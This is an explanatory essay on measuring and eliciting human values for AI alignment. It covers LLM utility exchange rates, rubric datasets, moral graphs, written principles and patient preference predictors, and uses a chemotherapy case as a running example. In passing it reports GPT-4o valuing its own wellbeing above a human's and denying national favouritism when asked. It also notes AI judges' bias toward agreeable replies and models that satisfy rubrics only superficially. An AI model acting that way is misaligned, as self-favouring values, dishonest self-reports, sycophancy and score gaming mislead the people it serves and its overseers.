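Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They estimated a utility for each outcome with the same normal-distribution formula that Siththaranjan and colleagues used for reward models. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that the model preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

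To find out how a model trades one kind of life against another, the team varied the number of lives, N, and fitted

U(N) = a ln N + b

for each country. Setting two such curves equal shows how many lives in one country the model treats as equivalent to one in another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny favouring any country's people if someone asks it directly.

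The figure of ten sounds more extreme than the choices behind it. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and each outcome has a standard deviation of 1. These are invented values, chosen to show how the formula works. An exchange rate of ten then requires a difference in b of

0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15

which means that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 79% of the time. If it did so 87% of the time, the exchange rate would be 25. The logarithm turns moderate changes in how often the model picks an option into large changes in the number of lives.

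The context of the question can cause changes of this size. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Changing the context had far more effect than rewording the question or varying the randomness of the output.

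Trhlik and colleagues also had the models rank 15 countries on six traits. For each model and trait, they compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, and 37% of these comparisons showed a significant difference. Some differences were significant even for life expectancy, which has a correct answer. For subjective traits, such as which country has better vibes, all five models leaned more towards richer countries when asked a bare question than they did on average across the contexts. Most tests use only bare questions, so they sample one end of the range of choices a model makes across contexts.

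The result counts against treating a fitted exchange rate as a fixed property of a model. In the life-stories study, GPT-5.4's answers gave more weight to longevity when it could reason first. An assistant could similarly value an extra month of life differently when talking to a patient than when drafting a report for her insurer. GPT-4o was not among the five models, so the result doesn't directly correct its exchange rate. Nor does it prove that models lack values of their own. A person ghostwriting a Reddit post has priorities, even if choosing what suits Reddit reveals little about them.

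### Knowing a value and acting on it

Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a model better preferences directly. Because a real citizens' assembly would have been impractical, they had a language model play citizens with profiles from the US census, and recorded how this simulated assembly chose between outcomes. They then trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to make the same choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell.

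The starting figure of 73.2% supports the view that the model already had much of the knowledge. But a language model made the assembly's choices, so the training brought one model closer to another model's estimate of what citizens want. The test also used the same A-or-B format as the training.

Mazeika and colleagues have a better measure of whether a model acts on its utilities. They ask it an open question, such as which painting it would save from a burning museum, and check whether it picks the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The Llama model did so 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards, and they conclude that the training mostly preserved whatever tendency the model already had to act on its utilities. Since there can be many paintings to choose from, 30% may be well above chance, but it also means that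 the preferences the team had measured and changed did not predict the model's choice in seven out of ten open questions.

Researchers who think knowledge solves most of the problem can reply that forced choices between a kayak and world poverty are artificial, and that an assistant's conduct in ordinary conversations is what matters. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that a model's choices in one format, whether odd or good, may not carry over to another. This gives the reply some support but also undermines the reassurance it offers, because a model that chooses well in one format may still choose badly in another.

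A current model could probably explain very well why the woman considering a third round of chemotherapy should make the decision herself. It could also choose that answer in a forced choice, and perhaps express it in the style of Seneca. To find out whether the model acts on this value, a developer would have to look at what it does when nobody has mentioned the value: whether it asks her what she wants the time for, whether its summary for her oncologist records that she may stop, and whether it still does both after the next round of unrelated training.

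## Collecting reasons, rubrics and principles as well as choices

A label doesn't record an annotator's reasons, so developers can ask people for more than a choice. They can collect written criteria for a good response, interview people about how they choose, give the model written principles, or use a particular person's past statements. Each can supply information that comparisons lack, but a language model usually has to summarise or apply what people say, so length, tone and fluent wording can influence the result again.

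### Criteria from a thousand people

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected rubrics from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 invented prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to +10 (a response should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After the team removed unusable material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

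The ratings show how much people care, which choices alone can't reveal. The criteria also show where people disagree. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the model to avoid religious commentary and another requires it to include the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, so it tends to drop minority views.

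In the full version, each criterion that a response satisfies contributes

mean rating × n^(1/4)

to its score, where n is the number of people who rated that criterion. The team then divides the total by the highest achievable score. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points before that division. If one person writes a criterion and gives it +10, it contributes 10. Nobody else sees or rates that criterion, so one person's firm demand can count almost as much as a moderate view shared by 16 people.

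In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three versions of a popular response: the original, a rewrite that incorporated some of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. The version with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. On the four original responses, agreement was only 61% for the full rubrics and 58% for the short ones, although the participants who ranked those responses had also supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly. But the original responses took different points of view, while the later ones were versions of a single answer, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how well rubrics handle disagreements about values.

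Criteria can reintroduce surface features. One rubric, for a parent who wants to talk to a child about being gay, rewards a response for including at least three conversation starters and a short script. This is partly a format requirement, but anyone can read it and delete it. The number of criteria is a less obvious problem. Prompts in the full version have 15.4 criteria on average, and a response usually has to be long to satisfy most of them. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training a model to maximise the score could encourage wordy, checklist-like answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

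Other researchers already train models on rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) describes about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics and reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with them outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by physicians. Because HealthBench also grades by rubric, the result shows that the model learned to satisfy rubrics, but it may not give patients better advice.

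Criteria seem to work best when people write them for a particular question. In *RubricRAG* (2026), evaluations that used such criteria were better at picking a good human-written response over a poor generated one than evaluations that used more general criteria or none.

### A rubric for the chemotherapy question

A first attempt at a rubric for the 79-year-old woman's question might have five criteria.

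| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Says that the decision is hers | Yes | No |
| 2. Asks what she wants the extra time for | Yes | No |
| 3. Treats how she would feel during that time as a reason for or against treatment | Yes | No |
| 4. Suggests discussing her family's feelings with them instead of using those feelings to press her | Yes | No |
| 5. Is sympathetic without exaggerating her prospects | Doubtful | Doubtful |

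The first criterion seems the most important, but it is also the easiest to satisfy by wording alone. Response B would pass if it added "Of course, the decision is entirely yours", even though it would still end by telling her not to give up.

Some criteria in published rubrics for health assistants are easier to satisfy with surface patterns than others. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) includes a criterion for a "professional yet warm" tone, which a model can satisfy with a few phrases. Another criterion, whether the assistant involves the patient in choosing between alternatives instead of deciding for them, is harder to fake. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a clinical model has to state separately whether it acknowledged the patient's values and whether they influenced its recommendation. The distinction is useful, but the model gives both answers itself, so it could claim an influence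 that wasn't there.

A better version of the first criterion would be: "Doesn't recommend either option until it knows what she wants the time for, and then gives advice that fits her aim and the medical facts." Graders could test it by adding different details to her question:

- She wants to feel well at her granddaughter's wedding in three weeks, and her oncologist expects the treatment to make her ill for most of that time.
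- She would accept months of sickness to meet a great-grandchild due in five months, and her oncologist thinks the treatment gives her a good chance of living that long.
- She wants to meet the same great-grandchild and is leaning towards treatment, but her oncologist expects it to add only two or three weeks to the two months she has left.

The advice should favour postponing or declining treatment in the first case and having it in the second. In the third, the assistant should tell her that treatment probably won't get her to the birth. A model that simply agrees with her would encourage her to go ahead with it. Saying that the decision is hers would be appropriate in all three cases, so a response can't earn the point for that alone.

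The new criterion requires graders to look at several conversations, because they can't tell from a single reply whether the advice would change with her aims. Research on internal pluralism found the same limitation in pairwise comparisons.

How the criteria combine also matters. If each is worth a fifth of the score, a reply that presses her to continue can still score 80% by meeting the other four. A developer who considers such pressure unacceptable could give a zero to any reply that fails the first criterion. Someone who thinks the assistant should first check whether she is depressed would add a sixth criterion. The rubric shows developers exactly what they disagree about, but they still have to decide whether the sixth criterion belongs.

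### Interviews and the moral graph

People often answer a question about their values with a slogan. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used GPT-4 to interview participants about what lay behind such answers. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult prompts, including one from a Christian girl thinking about having an abortion. If someone answered "abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good thing that rule protects, or what the person had paid attention to when making a choice of their own.

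Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as the things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, excluding those that matter only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a good conversation, but only the second check reflects a value. GPT-4 summarised each participant's value on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Two people who both say "honesty" may have different cards, one about the limits of the evidence and the other about how the listener could misunderstand.

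After an interview like this, a person's value could support a different reply to the woman. Someone might begin with "never give up", which sounds like Response B. When GPT-4 asks what they pay attention to, they might say they notice whether a patient still has something to look forward to. That is close to Response A's question about what she hopes to be well enough for.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. A value is wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. When a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, building up a "moral graph". PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages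 by their links, then picks out the values that people consider wiser than other highly ranked values.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a values card, and the process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. On the abortion question, women with relevant experience most often described the value "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is a promising sign that the method can recognise expertise without anyone appointing experts, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

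The team also finds the graph's coherence encouraging, since the arrows formed only one small circle. But the 100 arrows cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values, which leaves few opportunities for circles. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, which Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge could bias the votes. Researchers could check for this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If participants approved of both, their votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

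The cards themselves may be persuasive too. Participants selected cards written for their own question about as often as cards written for other questions (38.2% and 38.3% of the time). The team concludes that the values apply beyond the situations they came from. That may be right, but the rates would also be similar if people approved of any thoughtful, well-written card.

The study did not train a model. One proposed method is to look up the highest-ranked value for each situation and have annotators or another language model rate how well responses follow it. This would give annotators a much clearer standard than "pick the better response". But a reward model trained on these ratings could still learn a shortcut, such as rewarding responses that repeat phrases from the card.

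### Written principles

Developers can also write the standards themselves. In constitutional AI (2022), a language model judges responses against a short list of principles, and its judgements replace some of the human labels. Deliberative alignment trains a model to consult written policies as it reasons before answering. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, describes it as a prominent newer technique for reasoning models.

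OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI compared the document with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, many of whom agreed with it as written. Where they disagreed, the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility.

Anyone can read and criticise a principle, unlike a reward model's parameters. But principles are often vague. Klingefjord and colleagues quote one from an earlier public consultation: "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." More specific principles can still conflict. The Model Spec includes both "be empathetic" and "avoid overstepping". The first could favour Response B for its sympathy, while the second could count against Response B for its instruction not to give up.

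When a principle doesn't settle a case, the model applying it has to use its own judgment, so its biases affect the result. For example, the AI judges in the tests with counterfactual pairs usually preferred the more agreeable response. A judge with that bias could interpret "be empathetic" as "agree with the user", and the model it helps train would learn to agree even though the written principle doesn't require it.

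Researchers can also infer principles from existing preference pairs, an approach called inverse constitutional AI. A language model reads the pairs and suggests reasons why people might have made those choices. The researchers merge similar suggestions, test how well each one predicts the labels, and keep a short list. Movva and colleagues' program similarly finds and names the features that predict choices.

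In the earlier invented dataset, the rule "leaves the decision with the person who asked" fits the labels only slightly better than the rule "is longer". But once both rules are written down, a developer can look for the pairs on which they disagree. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the rules would disagree on about 100, and the first rule would match the labels on about 80 of those.

Like Movva and colleagues' program, the method can't identify which rules people would defend. But if annotators consistently favour bullet points, "use bullet points" should appear on the list, where someone can see it and remove it.

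### Predicting what a patient would want

The woman can explain her wishes now, but she may later become too ill to do so. Her family would then have to work out what she would have chosen, and relatives often get this wrong. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that in 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from the choices of people similar in traits such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that this would treat her as a typical member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggested instead using a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records, which they call the P4.

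The best-known evidence so far comes from a simpler kind of system. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. The models were up to 70.6% accurate, and all of them predicted more accurately than the people's own partners. The comparison with partners is more informative than the percentage, because if 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

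This study doesn't show that a language model can learn a person's wishes from emails. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet finished and formally tested their own detailed prototype. They also cite a study in which a language model predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy from interviews. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that the model in that study had the interview transcript in its prompt. She expects a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) to work less well, because it would have to learn from years of messages through training.

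Marchegiani's main argument is a dilemma. If the woman stated in her messages what treatment she would want, her family and doctors should read them. They would then also know when she wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking, all of which training discards. If she didn't state her wishes, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from its general training data but still sound like her. Such training reliably reproduces a person's style, and a grieving family could easily mistake that style for her actual wishes. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and context.

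The dilemma leaves out the possibility that many remarks each provide a little evidence. Suppose the woman seems equally likely to accept or refuse treatment, and her letters contain five remarks that are each twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. If the remarks are independent, the odds that she would refuse are 2⁵, or 32 to 1. A model could detect this pattern, whereas her family might not. But remarks by one person are rarely independent, so five complaints about hospital food, for example, wouldn't be five separate pieces of evidence that she would refuse chemotherapy.

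A P4 should pass the same kind of test as a reward model. Researchers could rewrite a volunteer's messages in another person's style without changing any opinions, retrain the P4 and check whether its predictions stay the same. If they instead kept the style and reversed the opinions about treatment, the predictions should change. Researchers could also ask the volunteers what they would choose, as Earp and colleagues propose doing to compare a P4 with relatives.

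Even a prediction that was correct when she could last decide may be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict. The same problem affects relatives' judgments and advance directives, and Earp and colleagues answer many objections by comparing the P4 with what families have now. They see it as one source of information among several, and think it might also help relatives feel that the decision doesn't rest on them alone. Critics also worry about privacy, the curated picture people give of themselves on social media, and possible harm to family relationships. A more basic objection is that part of the value of a patient deciding for herself lies in working out which of her wishes to endorse, and a correct prediction can't do that for her.

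These objections are weaker if the woman uses the tool before she loses the capacity to decide, because she can still correct its mistakes about what she wants. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to approve or edit. NUS Medicine's project, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, has also moved toward this approach. It presents people with scenarios and learns how they weigh priorities such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others.

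### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences, so better evidence about those preferences wouldn't resolve their objection. They give several reasons besides the point that people construct their preferences from deeper values.

People may have no fixed exchange rate between their values. The woman may care about time with her family and about not spending her last months in hospital, without thinking that any amount of one equals some amount of the other. A single reward score requires such a rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make these trade-offs, but not as a general account of what people want.

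Preferences also change over time and between situations, so it is unclear which of them an assistant should satisfy. Rational choice theory doesn't help, because it requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable. A patient could consistently prefer a chatbot that lies to her about her prospects.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role. A good medical adviser tells patients the truth about their odds, explains the options and doesn't take over the decision, even if a particular patient would rate flattery higher. The people affected, in this case perhaps patients, families and doctors, should negotiate these standards. Different kinds of AI system could follow different standards, so nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into one score.

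People negotiating standards will prefer some to others, so preferences still play a part, but these people are answering a different question from annotators who compare replies. An annotator asked to pick the better of two replies gives an overall preference, in which a liking for warmth can outweigh everything else. If asked instead whether a reply leaves the decision with the patient, the annotator applies one agreed standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to current methods partly because those methods treat these two kinds of judgement as the same. Developers could therefore keep collecting human judgements but ask more specific questions.

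### Why choices are still needed

The strongest argument for collecting preferences is that the alternatives depend on what people say about their values, which can be vague or wrong. For example, nearly everyone can agree that an assistant should respect patients, even people who would choose opposite replies to the woman, but they have to show what they mean by respect when they choose between replies.

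People can also be mistaken about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They explained the choice by its quality, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. An annotator who picks a reply because it is long may likewise sincerely explain that it was more respectful. If developers turned that explanation into a rubric, they would record a value that played no part in the choice.

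Choices can also be very informative when the options are simple. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small model fitted to 20 of a person's decisions about kidney patients predicted that person's other decisions with about 82% accuracy. Accuracy was about 76% when people could also say they were undecided. Language models given the same 20 decisions as examples in their prompt hardly improved. The decisions therefore contained enough information to predict most of each person's other choices, but the language models made little use of it.

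This defence shows that stated values need checking against choices. It doesn't show that satisfying preferences should be the goal, because something can be good evidence for a value without being that value. The shoppers' choices revealed that position mattered to them, but it doesn't follow that a shop should serve its customers by moving stockings to the right. Choices can correct what people say only if the options separate the value from the surface features that usually accompany it.

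A useful set of choices for the woman would vary the things she has to weigh. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* does this with pairs of cancer treatments that differ in expected survival, long-term survival, limits on health and cost. Suppose she says that feeling well matters more to her than living longer, but repeatedly picks the treatment that offers more time and more sickness. She may have left out a condition, such as that she would put up with almost anything until the great-grandchild is born. Or she may have picked the larger number of months because it came first on the page. An assistant trained only on her choices would recommend the treatment with more time and more sickness, while one that relied only on her statement would advise against it. Someone should show her the mismatch and ask whether she wants to change her statement or her choices.
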